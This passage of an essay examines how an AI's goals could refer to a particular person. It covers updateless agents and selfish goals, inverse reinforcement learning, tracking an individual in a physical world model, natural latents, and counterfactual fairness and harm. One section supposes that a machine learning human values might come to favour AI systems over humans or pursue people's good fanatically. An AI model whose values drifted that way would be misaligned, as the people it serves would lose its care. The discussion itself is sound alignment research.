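- **It stops caring about others as it learns.** The agent begins by caring about everyone. After each observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, until it cares only about itself. It too would sometimes want to change its goal.

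A thought experiment called Counterfactual Mugging shows why two of these designs are unstable. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for, say, 100 pounds. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you 10,000 pounds, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 pounds

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. But once you know that the coin has landed tails, paying just costs you 100 pounds. An agent that cares only about its own future perceptions will refuse, and so will one that has stopped caring about the version of itself that saw heads. Either would have done better by committing itself to pay before the toss.

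An updateless agent pays without needing to commit itself beforehand, because it chooses a policy by its value across both outcomes of the toss and keeps to that policy after seeing tails. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes this attitude as "You're all your copies at once."

An updateless agent needs a utility function that stays the same whatever the agent observes. The function may give different copies of the agent different weights, as long as the weights are fixed from the start. It can't be a function like S, in which x is whoever the agent turns out to be. An updateless agent can therefore be selfish only if its goal already specifies who "me" refers to.

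The discussion below Wei Dai's essay includes a simpler example, in which someone is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Suppose that before the copying, the person expects to become either copy with equal probability. The person's expected gain is ½ × 1 = 0.5 if the chooser takes the one unit, and ½ × 2 = 1 if the chooser gives the other copy two. So a selfish person wants the chooser to benefit the other copy, but the chooser, also selfish, will take the one unit.

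It isn't obvious what a selfish agent should do about this. An AI of the third kind would freeze its current values. A human might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to undo the changes. But Wei Dai points out that someone who undid all of them would care about everyone again and would no longer be selfish.

One commenter replied that people don't need a description of themselves to have a fixed selfish goal, because a brain can point to the person it is in. The commenter compared this to a number that gives the position of some data on a computer. The number doesn't describe the data, but it refers to the right data as long as it stays on that computer. This seems a plausible account of how a baby could come to care about itself. The comparison also shows what can go wrong when someone copies a goal, since the same number on another computer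 would refer to different data.

An AI with the Alice goal avoids these difficulties, as long as someone has already fixed whom "Alice" refers to. The same commenter observed that concern for one particular individual suits a consistent agent well when the agent isn't that individual. In this respect, an AI that looks after Alice is easier to build than one that looks after itself.

### Copies that want different things

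Two nationalists may both believe in "my country, right or wrong" and end up on opposite sides of a war. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, uses this example to show that identical agents can have different preferences. Two copies of a person with the goal "everything to me!" may have identical brains, yet each prefers the outcome in which she gets the chocolate. In the selfish goal S, the copies have the same function but put different individuals in place of x.

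A copy's preferences also depend on what she counts as herself. Armstrong considers an experiment in which the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they create two identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, in separate rooms. If it lands heads, they create only one of them, chosen with equal probability. Each woman they create can spend X pounds on a coupon that pays one pound if the coin landed tails. The women can't tell which of them they are, so they will all make the same choice.

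Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A *physically* selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty. A *psychologically* selfish one does the same if both women exist, but counts Snow White as herself if only Snow White exists. The table gives the value of buying the coupon from Sleeping Beauty's point of view.

| Outcome | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
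|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −X | −X |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −X |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − X | 1 − X |

Weighting these values by their probabilities gives

Physically selfish: ½ − ¾X

Psychologically selfish: ½ − X

So a physically selfish woman should buy the coupon at any price below two thirds of a pound, and a psychologically selfish one only below half a pound. Both women agree about the coin and the money, and both care only about "me". Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that could change their definition of it would have a reason to.

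Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of the coin toss. It treats the choices of identical agents as linked, since whatever one decides, the other will too. This lets copies coordinate on a choice like buying the coupon, but it doesn't make them agree about who should get the chocolate.

Unselfish AI systems can disagree in the same way if their goals contain a "my". Suppose a company installs one copy of an assistant for Alice and another for Bob, each with the goal of helping "my user". Alice's copy can give one unit of wellbeing to Alice or two to Bob. Before installation, when the assistant has no information about which user it will serve, its goal favors having Alice's copy help Bob. Once installed, Alice's copy helps Alice. If the company instead gave one copy the goal of helping Alice and the other the goal of helping Bob, the copies would still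 disagree, but neither copy's goal would depend on learning where it was installed.

### Teaching a machine what "we" want

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone wants by watching what they do. A machine that used it to learn human values would soon notice that humans care about humans. But this observation has three readings, and one can argue that each of them leads to trouble if the machine takes on the value as its own:

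- **De re: they care about humans in particular.** A machine with this value would care about humans too. But the reading makes it a coincidence that, of all the species on Earth, humans happened to pick their own.
- **De dicto: they care about whatever has some quality, and humans have it.** The quality might be intelligence or moral judgment. If the machine decided that AI systems had more of it, it would care more about them.
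- **De se: they care about "us".** This reading fits the evidence best, because evolution would favour creatures that care about their own kind. But a machine that cared about "us" would care about AI systems.

One could simply give the machine the de re value, even though that value explains human behaviour poorly. The objection is that this would separate the value from people's reasons for holding it. The machine would care about humans for no reason, and might pursue their good inflexibly or fanatically.

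A natural objection is that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't make this mistake. A machine that watches a particular human try to get a cookie learns that *this human* wants the cookie. It won't start wanting cookies itself unless someone takes extra steps to make it. The objector can still accept that the problem may arise for vaguer proposals, such as telling a machine to learn human values and then adopt them.

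A defender of the argument can answer that the goal "this human gets a cookie" is enough to act on only in a toy world. A real assistant has to know why the person wants the cookie, how hungry they are and whether it would be bad for them. Otherwise, it would keep supplying cookies regardless of what else the person cared about. To understand the person's reasons, it must know whether their values are de re, de dicto or de se. If it adopted those values thoroughly enough to understand them, it might not be able to keep them separate from its own.

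The objection seems right for goals about one person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot watching people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The paper gives the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, and lets it learn what the human finds rewarding.

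In one of their examples, a human, H, likes paperclips and staples, and a number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much H prefers paperclips. Making *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. H knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from what H makes. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. These are worth 90θ, 90(1 − θ) and 50, so it should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if the estimate is below 4/9, and otherwise 50 of each. What the robot learns about θ changes what it makes, but *p* and *q* are the numbers of paperclips and staples that H owns, so the robot never comes to want any for itself.

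Alice's selfish goal is for S(w, x) to be high, with herself as x. A machine can learn from her how S depends on the life of x and then always put Alice in place of x, which gives it the Alice goal. If it put itself there, it would want for itself what Alice wants for herself. To understand why Alice wants a cookie, the machine needs to know more about S, such as how the value of a cookie depends on whether x is hungry, but it doesn't need to put itself in place of x.

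This also removes most of the threat from the de se reading of "humans care about humans". If Alice cares about "us", she cares about those of the same kind as her, and a machine that keeps Alice in place of x will care about them too. It has no reason to replace them with others of *its* kind. On the de re reading, a value that picks out humans may be a coincidence if evolution produced it, but developers would be choosing it deliberately.

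The answer to the objection is more convincing when it comes to groups. "Humans", "those of the same kind as Alice" and "anyone who can suffer" may all fit what Alice does in ordinary life, but they can refer to different groups if there are simulated people or conscious AI systems. Watching her behaviour in a world without such beings may not show which she means. A machine with only a list of humans couldn't work out whether she cares about these beings, so it does need to understand her reasons. If it concludes that she cares about anyone who can suffer, and some AI systems can suffer, then helping them may be a correct reading of her values.

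Perry's distinction explains why the argument also counts against methods that train a machine to imitate people. Imitation can reproduce the state that leads someone to say "I want to stay alive", but if that state comes to guide the machine's actions, the "I" in it will refer to the machine. Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this because its designers specify in the model whose wants the machine is learning about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include H in their definition as one of the two players. But a machine that receives only camera images, sounds and messages would first have to work out which part of the world is H.

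## How could a machine find and follow one person in a physical model of the world?

Suppose that, in addition to images and sounds, a machine has a simulation of Alice's surroundings that gives the position of every molecule, and it has to work out which molecules are hers. Wentworth, who also described the pointers problem, posed a simpler version of this task in *Pointing to a Flower* (2020). He asked how to write code that keeps track of one particular flower in a molecular simulation of a garden.

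The user may draw a boundary around the flower at the start. After that, the code should be able to list the molecules in the flower at any time, or draw the flower without its background. It has to work even as the flower replaces its molecules, moves, blooms, and wilts, and even if the flower grows among others that look the same. If the flower has rotted away, the code may report an error.

### Simple rules that fail

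Wentworth goes through several obvious definitions and gives a counterexample to each. Most of them fail for people too.

| The flower is... | Why this fails for the flower | Why it fails for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| the molecules that were inside the boundary at the start | Most of its molecules turn over regularly. | So do hers. |
| whatever is in the place where the user drew the boundary | The flower may move. | She gets up and leaves. |
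| whatever looks like the thing inside the boundary | It may bloom or wilt, and other flowers may look like it. | She ages, and she may have a twin. |
| an instance of a recurring pattern | There may be no other flowers. | The pattern may be "person", which also fits Bob. |
| a dense region connected to the original one | Someone may dunk it in a bucket of water. | She goes swimming. |
| the contents of cells with matching DNA, and whatever is close to them | A technique called expansion microscopy swells a specimen and can burst its cells, but it is still the same flower. Clones also share DNA. | Identical twins share DNA. |

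One commenter thought image recognition had nearly solved the problem. Wentworth replied that a network trained to recognise flowers can't tell two similar flowers apart without further training. The commenter answered that commercial systems identify faces they never saw in training well enough to approve payments, and that some tracking systems use continuity of movement, so they don't mix up twins. These methods are probably good enough for a camera in Alice's house. But Wentworth wants a definition that would still work if the simulation switched from classical to quantum physics, and there is no guarantee that a network trained on pictures or scans would.

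### Boundaries defined by information

His own proposal starts from what people can learn about a flower from a distance. Its outer shape affects air currents, raindrops and the image in an onlooker's eye. The arrangement of its cells has almost no detectable effect on anything across the garden, because the noisy motion of everything in between drowns it out.

Let X be the variables inside the boundary and Y the variables far away. A summary f(X) is good enough if, once we know it, the rest of X tells us nothing more about Y:

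P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

The boundary covers the whole simulated period, so it is a shape in space and time. It begins where the user drew it. Wentworth proposes that the flower's boundary is one where slight changes to the rest of the shape would not make the necessary summary smaller.

Suppose, for example, that 10 bits of information about the flower reach the rest of the garden, and that its internal structure contains another 1,000 bits, which stay much the same from day to day. If the boundary follows the flower, the summary needs 10 bits. If the boundary stays put when someone moves the flower, the flower's structure is inside the boundary on Monday and far outside it on Tuesday. Because Monday's structure is an excellent guide to Tuesday's, the summary must then include all 1,010 bits. The summary is also longer, at 60 bits, if the boundary follows the flower but leaves behind a petal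 with 50 bits of internal structure.

This handles all the counterexamples in the table. The method still works when molecules are replaced, if the structure persists, and water wipes out fine detail at least as well as air does. Nobody needs to know the structure. Wentworth has never mapped the veins of the flower outside his apartment, but he expects them to branch today roughly as they did yesterday, and the method only needs a model that includes this expectation.

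An oddly shaped boundary can need an even smaller summary. For example, it could follow every particle that had ever touched the flower, so that almost no information about the flower got out. Wentworth would rule this out by adding the complexity of the boundary to the size of the summary. Tracking each air molecule might save the 10 bits, but describing the boundary would take millions. This penalty doesn't exclude a boundary that expands to contain the whole garden, because that shape is simple and leaves nothing outside that would need a summary. Wentworth asks only for a *local* minimum, so a search that starts close to the flower doesn't have to end up with the whole garden. But an AI that looked for the best boundary overall might identify the entire city as Alice.

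Determinism causes a different difficulty, because information in this sense requires uncertainty. If a machine knows every molecule's position exactly, and the laws of physics leave nothing to chance, then it learns nothing new about the outside of the flower by examining the inside, and every boundary scores zero. Wentworth thinks that even a superintelligence with perfect knowledge should be able to use the idea of a flower, so he doesn't rely on the fact that real observers are always uncertain. He suggests requiring the summary to also predict what would happen far away if someone intervened, for example by moving a cell. A deterministic world still has causes and effects, so there would still be something to minimise. He expects chaos to hide the effects of most tiny interventions, much as noise does, but admits that this answer is "very hand-wavy".

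Fine detail does sometimes escape. Microwaves might carry information about the flower's interior out of the garden. Wentworth would count the microwaves as nearby, and he expects noise to destroy that information when they hit something, unless somebody has set up an instrument to detect them. Instruments often do record such detail about people. If a hospital keeps a detailed scan of Alice's brain, the summary has to include whatever the scan recorded. A boundary around Alice could still be a local minimum, but its advantage over other boundaries shrinks as the records about her improve.

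### Parts, wholes and copies

A petal is an object too, so a boundary that follows it should also be a local minimum. Wentworth relies on the user's original boundary to settle which object the code should follow. That boundary can be rough, because the code can look for the nearest local minimum. The code won't find one for every region people can describe. "This cubic metre of air" has no natural continuation five minutes later, since it could mean the same place, the same molecules, or wherever the wind has carried them. The seat of a one-piece plastic chair has no boundary of its own, but people can track it by its position in the chair.

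Some local minima are things people would never think of, such as the flower minus one particular cell. Wentworth accepts this and says that anyone shown such a thing could keep track of it. For a goal about Alice, the choice between her body and her brain matters more. Both persist, so both should have good boundaries, and in ordinary life it makes little difference which one the machine follows. It would matter a great deal if surgeons moved her brain to another body, and developers who had drawn the boundary around all of Alice might not have thought about which they meant.

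When a bacterium divides, or someone builds a second ship from the discarded planks of the first, Wentworth expects several boundaries to fit the starting conditions. He regards this as a success, since people also see more than one reasonable answer in these cases. If someone rebuilt a ship from its old parts so that it matched the original down to the molecules, he thinks the method would unambiguously count it as the same ship, because all the information carries over.

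By the same reasoning, the criterion would probably count an exact simulation made from a scan of Alice as a continuation of her, provided the low-level model represents what goes on inside the computer. If the scan left her unharmed, a boundary around Alice alone would need a very long summary, because a computer far away would contain nearly all of her internal structure. Enclosing the computer as well would shorten the summary. Taken literally, the criterion therefore favours treating the woman and her copy as one scattered object, which is a poor basis for a goal meant to follow the original Alice. A developer could require the boundary to stay in one piece, but they would then be deciding who Alice is, because the information in the simulation doesn't determine that.

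### A wave, a flame and a swinging ball

Wentworth proposed testing the idea on a wave because he had no simulated flower, and a wave takes much less computation to simulate. The particles in a wave change as it moves, and it can change shape and pass other waves that look the same. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a test.

The closest work is Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once we know the blanket's state, also knowing the inside doesn't help us predict the outside. Their algorithm labels each observed element at each moment as part of an object, its blanket or the environment, and looks for labels that give a simple account of how the whole system moves. An element's label can change over time, but not directly from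 object to environment.

Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames, each burning along a fuse. In the best-scoring solutions, the object was the burning zone, which moved along the stationary fuse. When one flame went out, the object disappeared. In some lower-scoring runs, the object was the burned part of the fuse instead. The best-scoring solutions are encouraging for Wentworth because a flame is a travelling wave and keeps none of its matter.

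Their other experiments are less encouraging for following an individual. In a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls, the ball at one end swings in and the ball at the other end flies out. The algorithm most often gave the label "object" to whichever balls were moving, so the object was one ball before the collision and another ball after it. This describes the motion sensibly, but it tracks a role rather than a particular ball, much as the user goal does. In a simulated cell, the outer membrane received a new label when it grew structures like flagella, whereas Wentworth wants his flower to count as the same flower after that sort of change.

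The algorithm also finds its own objects instead of starting from one that a user has marked. It needs a steady supply of observations, without which its labels soon drift towards being equally likely. An AI that compares possible futures has to follow Alice through events that nobody has observed, so Beck and Ramstead would need to make their planned improvements before the algorithm could do this.

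### From later times to other histories

Even a perfect method for following the flower would cover only one history at a time. That is enough for ordinary planning, because all the possible futures start from the same present, where a user can draw the boundary.

It can also reach some histories that diverged earlier. We learn as much about Monday's flower from Tuesday's as we do about Tuesday's from Monday's, so a machine with a record of the past could also follow Alice backwards. To find her in the history where her parents gave her up for adoption, it would trace her from today back to the newborn, then forwards along the other branch.

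Tracing a person back past conception leads to an egg and a sperm in two different bodies. A developer who accepts origin essentialism, the view that a person could only have come from their actual egg and sperm, could mark both cells and check whether they meet in the other history. But if the histories diverged before those cells formed, they have no shared egg or sperm to mark. An updateless agent that evaluates policies from the beginning of the universe cannot mark anyone this way, because no egg or sperm exists at that point.

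In such a history, the method could match someone with Alice only by resemblance. It seems better for the method to report an error, as Wentworth allows when the flower has rotted, and for the scenario to be scored by whatever rule the goal has for scenarios without Alice.

### Finding preferences in a grid of cells

After finding Alice's body, a machine still has to work out what would be good for her. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) addresses this problem. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Economists usually begin with a list of agents and their utility functions, but a physical world doesn't come with such a list.

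Oesterheld's model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each have one of a few states and change step by step according to a fixed rule. A *structure* is any finite set of cells together with their states. To work out what a structure wants, he imagines that somebody chose it in order to maximise a utility function u, and asks which u best explains the choice. If str@i means that the structure exists at time step i, Bayes' theorem gives

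P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

P(u) is higher for simpler goals. P(str@i | u) is higher for structures that serve the goal well, but lower if many other structures would serve it equally well. The formula therefore doesn't assign every object a desire to increase entropy, although entropy increases around all of them.

Suppose there are only two candidates for a structure's goal. One is warmth, with a prior probability of 0.2, and the other is indifference, with 0.8. Someone who wanted warmth would choose this structure with probability 0.04, and someone indifferent would choose it with probability 0.01. Both products are 0.008, so the probability that it wants warmth is 0.5. In a history h that scores 10 for warmth and 0 for indifference, its welfare is 5. In general, the welfare of a structure is

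U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h), summed over all possible utility functions u

and the value of the history is the sum of this over every structure at every time step.

Each utility function u applies to the whole history. If the formula ignored time, two identical structures in the same cells at different times would have the same utility functions, so neither could care about its own happiness without caring equally about the other's. Oesterheld therefore includes the time step i in the formula. He considers letting each structure care only about what happens from its own time onwards, but rejects this because the past can seem to depend on a present choice, as in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted what you will choose.

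Like the mark in a centred world, the cells and the time step identify which of two identical structures is "me". This is enough within one history. In another history, the same cells at the same time may contain Bob or empty space, so the coordinates don't help to find Alice there. Oesterheld doesn't need to find her, because his impersonal total counts whoever exists. It also counts every finite set of cells, so Alice, Alice without her left hand, and Alice with her chair enter the sum separately.

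A goal about Alice could combine his formula with Wentworth's boundary. If Aᵢ is the structure inside her boundary at time i, the goal would add up only

Σ U(Aᵢ@i), over the time steps when she exists

This counts her once at each moment. It also makes a longer life score higher if each moment has positive welfare, which a developer might or might not want. The combination is a definition that can't be run as a program, because Oesterheld's sums are incomputable, they would require knowledge of every particle in the real world, and P(str@i | u) depends on an unsettled theory of rational choice. He also warns that trivial structures with trivial preferences might make up most of the total. Restricting the sum to Alice avoids that problem if the boundary around her is drawn correctly.

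### Concepts that two world models share

An AI may replace its model of the world with a better one, and a boundary drawn around certain molecules is useless if the new model doesn't contain molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's.

They consider two agents, say a person and an AI, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent infers a latent variable that explains how the parts are related. The AI's latent variable C is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

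- **Mediation.** Once we know C, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out C from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is a good example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either one. Once we know it, we learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if the person's latent variable also satisfies mediation, C is guaranteed to be a function of it, whatever that variable is, if and only if C is natural. If C is natural, X₁ and X₂ each determine it. The person's variable accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must determine C too. Conversely, suppose C is guaranteed to be a function of the person's variable. That variable could be X₁ itself, which trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂, so X₁ must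 determine C. The same argument applies to X₂, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

The theorem tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question. But many pairs of observables have no natural latent variable, even approximately.

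The mathematics is the same for individuals and kinds. For example, bias is a property of one particular die, and 500 rolls are enough to estimate it well. The closest example to following a person is a system in which part of the state stays the same while the rest becomes scrambled. The unchanged part is then approximately a natural latent variable between the earlier and later states. For Alice at breakfast and Alice at supper, it might include her genome, scars and oldest memories.

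But the theorem applies here only if both agents already agree that X₁ is Alice at breakfast and X₂ is Alice at supper, and finding her at supper was the original problem. The variable also describes what she is like, so an exact copy would have the same value. It leaves out her mood at breakfast if nothing about her at supper reveals it. A goal about her wellbeing would need other observables, perhaps her face and voice at the same moment.

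A commenter on John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) complained that the theory lumps together things as different as a particular rigid body and the general concept "tree", which semantics keeps apart. In the update, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold but reports that his main focus has moved on. He still wants to know how to represent such variables, what laws relate them, and how to fill in low-level detail from a high-level description. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces a newer theory by Sam Eisenstat with similar goals and methods. It allows many latent variables at once, each attached to its own group of observations. A model could therefore have one variable for Alice and another for people in general, but someone would still have to decide which observations were of Alice.

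Changing models may be less of an obstacle than it sounds if the AI has already met Alice. When the AI adopts a new model, it can use the old one to find where she is now, and both models should predict the same recording from a camera pointed at that spot. If they do, the developers can draw a new boundary around her in the new model. They could then use natural latent variables to check that what is inside the boundary has the same lasting features as before. They need to do this for only one moment in the actual world, because the boundary method can follow her from there.

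## How do causal models hold an individual fixed when the facts about them change?

A doctor who wonders whether Alice would have recovered without a drug works from a medical file that already has her name on it, not from a molecular simulation in which the doctor would have to draw a boundary around her. Statisticians and computer scientists often answer such questions with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others and on background factors. Researchers have used these models to define what it means for an AI system to treat one person fairly, or to harm her.

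### Infer, change, recompute

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of causal models developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has observed variables, such as whether a patient took a drug, and background variables, U, which none of the observed variables cause. The value of each observed variable is a function of U and the observed variables that cause it. U and these functions together determine the values of all the observed variables, so two patients in the model can differ only if their values of U differ.

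Suppose a patient's health score is

Y = 2T + U

where T is 1 if she takes the drug and 0 if she doesn't, and U stands for everything else that affects her score. Alice took the drug and scored 5. Pearl's method works out her score without it in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer U from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, Alice's U is 3.
2. **Action.** Replace whatever led her to take the drug with T = 0.
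3. **Prediction.** Recompute Y with the same U. This gives 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

So Alice would have scored 3. In practice the data rarely determine U exactly, so the first step gives a probability distribution over its possible values.

The answer is about Alice because the third step reuses the value of U from the first. If U averages 1 among all patients, untreated patients score 1 on average, but that is a fact about patients in general. Pearl draws the reasoning as a "twin network", two copies of the model that share one set of background variables.

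Using the same U in both scenarios is a stipulation of the kind Kripke described. The modeller decides that the hypothetical scenario is about Alice, so nobody has to search it for her. But having a U of 3 is not what makes someone Alice. Another patient may also have a U of 3, and Alice's U might have been 2 if she had slept badly. U contains whatever we hold fixed for a particular question, whether or not it is essential to her.

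The equations also contain assumptions that no experiment can check, as Kusner and colleagues warn. Suppose U is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Under the equation above, untreated patients score 1 or 3, and treated patients score 3 or 5. In an alternative model, untreated patients still score U, but treated patients score 6 − U. Treated patients again score 3 or 5, equally often. A trial can't distinguish the two models, because nobody both takes the drug and goes without it. But Alice's treated score of 5 means that she would have scored 3 without the drug in the first model, and 1 in the second. We can learn from a trial which scores occur with and without treatment, but we need a theory of how the drug works to know which of them belong to the same person.

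### Would the decision have been the same?

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be a protected attribute such as race or sex, and X the other facts in her file. Let Ŷ(a, U) be the prediction we get by setting A to a and recomputing everything with background factors U. The prediction is fair if, for every y and every other value a′ that A could take,

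P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides have the same condition after the bar, so both use what we can infer about U from the actual applicant's file. By using the same condition, the definition assumes that she would still be the same person if her race or sex were different.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A driver in the group with X = 5 has U = 4. If she had not belonged to the group, her U would still have been 4, but her X would have been 4 instead of 5, so a price based on X alone is unfair to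 her. A price based on X − A is fair because X − A is 4 either way. In this example, the insurer has to take race into account to be fair.

Comparing her with someone else gives the wrong answer. A driver outside the group who also has X = 5 has U = 5, and he pays more than she does under the fair rule because he is a more aggressive driver. Kusner and colleagues also point out that a system could pass a test of average effects while discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

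"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its approach on records of 21,790 students at American law schools. One version inferred each student's "knowledge" from grades and test scores, after allowing for the effects of race and sex, and used it to predict first-year grades. Its error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex. Making the predictions fair therefore reduced accuracy slightly, and they were fair only if the assumed causal model was right.

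The definition is still in use. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an "Unfairness Score", the fraction of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic group did. The score can't be applied directly when records of people's race or sex are incomplete, which is the problem the survey addresses.

### A white Eddie Murphy

In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy, who is Black, puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, uses this example to explain why many statisticians deny that race can be a cause. One of them, Paul Holland, wrote in 1986 that a unit whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit". On this view, talking about a white Eddie Murphy is meaningless, because living as a Black man in the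 United States has shaped everything about him since birth.

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection is that race is the wrong kind of thing to switch. She holds that centuries of slavery, segregation and other social practices created racial categories, and that race affects what a person's other traits mean to people. Changing someone's race while keeping "everything else" the same would therefore treat race as a matter of skin colour and similar signs. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a parallel argument about sex. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to counterfactual fairness, which requires a "counterfactual version of the same person" with a different race. They suspect that only an outdated biological theory of race could supply one.

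One worry is that a white man could not be Murphy. This is correct if race depends on ancestry and nobody could have had different ancestors. The worry is less serious if race depends on how a society classifies people, as the social theory of race holds, because the same man could have been born into a society that classified him differently.

Holding a person fixed through U worsens the other worry, that we can't change race and leave the rest of the person alone. U can contain only what race does not affect. If race has affected Murphy's schooling, speech, income and humour, very little of him is left in U, and recomputing his life from it gives a man with little in common with him. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that this is the real issue and that the question of personal identity can be set aside. That seems right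 if we only want to know whether race is a cause. The question is harder to set aside for Kusner and colleagues, who present their definition as a standard of fairness to an individual.

They reply that "changing someone's race" is shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if making all of them together is not. Researchers have made one of these changes by sending employers CVs that were identical except for the names. In one experiment, CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

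The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin use such experiments to make the employer the subject of the counterfactual, holding the employer fixed and varying the race that the employer perceives. An employer who reads "Jamal" instead of "Greg" is still the same employer, so the puzzle about identity disappears. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this again reduces race to its signs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that such studies could decide a claim in court, so it matters a lot whether an effect of perceived race is the same thing as discrimination.

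Weinberger prefers to say that the experiment changes a *signal* of race. With this description, we don't need to know how many people were on the hiring committee or when each formed an impression. We also don't have to imagine a different life for the applicant. A woman who was turned down last week isn't asking what would have happened if she had lived as a member of another race since birth, in which case she might never have applied.

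The newest reply does not try to hold the applicant fixed. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) compare race to the colour red. If a bird pecks at anything red, we can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red, and both are true at different levels of detail. They similarly treat race as a summary of many finer traits and social relations, so changing someone's race means changing some of those. They accept that this would arguably produce a different person, but don't think it matters. We can learn what smoking does by comparing similar smokers and non-smokers, even if a particular smoker would have been a very different person without cigarettes. Their method resembles Lewis's counterparts more than Pearl's shared U, and like Lewis's, it leaves open which similarities count. Mossé and colleagues consider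 that partly a moral choice and want modellers to state it openly.

We can also keep a person's race fixed and change the background, asking what initial conditions would have had to be different, as Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) propose in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*. Philosophers call this "backtracking". In the drug example, we might suppose that Alice took the drug and scored only 3, and work back to a U of 1. The question is still about Alice although her U has changed, which confirms that U isn't what makes her Alice. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) continues this line of work.

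Greiner and Rubin's approach is often the easiest way for a developer to test an AI system. The developer can change the name in Alice's file, run the system again and compare the results, without deciding whether the altered file still describes Alice. But this detects only the effects of the name. If discrimination also lowered her test scores, the developer has to estimate what those scores would otherwise have been, which requires a model of Alice.

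### Harm to one patient

Changing a patient's treatment is less puzzling than changing her race, because her life up to the treatment stays the same. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of those who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | Survive | Would have died untreated, but live | Would have lived untreated, but die |
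|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

A system that compares only survival rates ranks the treatments equally. Doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

Richens and colleagues measure this by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If we leave out background information such as medical history, the harm done by action a with outcome y is

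harm(a, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, y) × max(0, value(y′) − value(y)), summed over the possible outcomes y′

Y(ā) is the outcome the same patient would have had under the default. The condition "a, y" means that we infer her background factors from what actually happened to her and reuse them. Without that step, we could only compare one group's survival rate with another's, and we could not fill in the last column of the table. A trial of Treatment 2 would not reveal its 10% harm rate, because the survival rates alone are compatible with any harm rate from 0% to 20%. The 10% figure assumes that the treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have lived under the default and patients who would have died.

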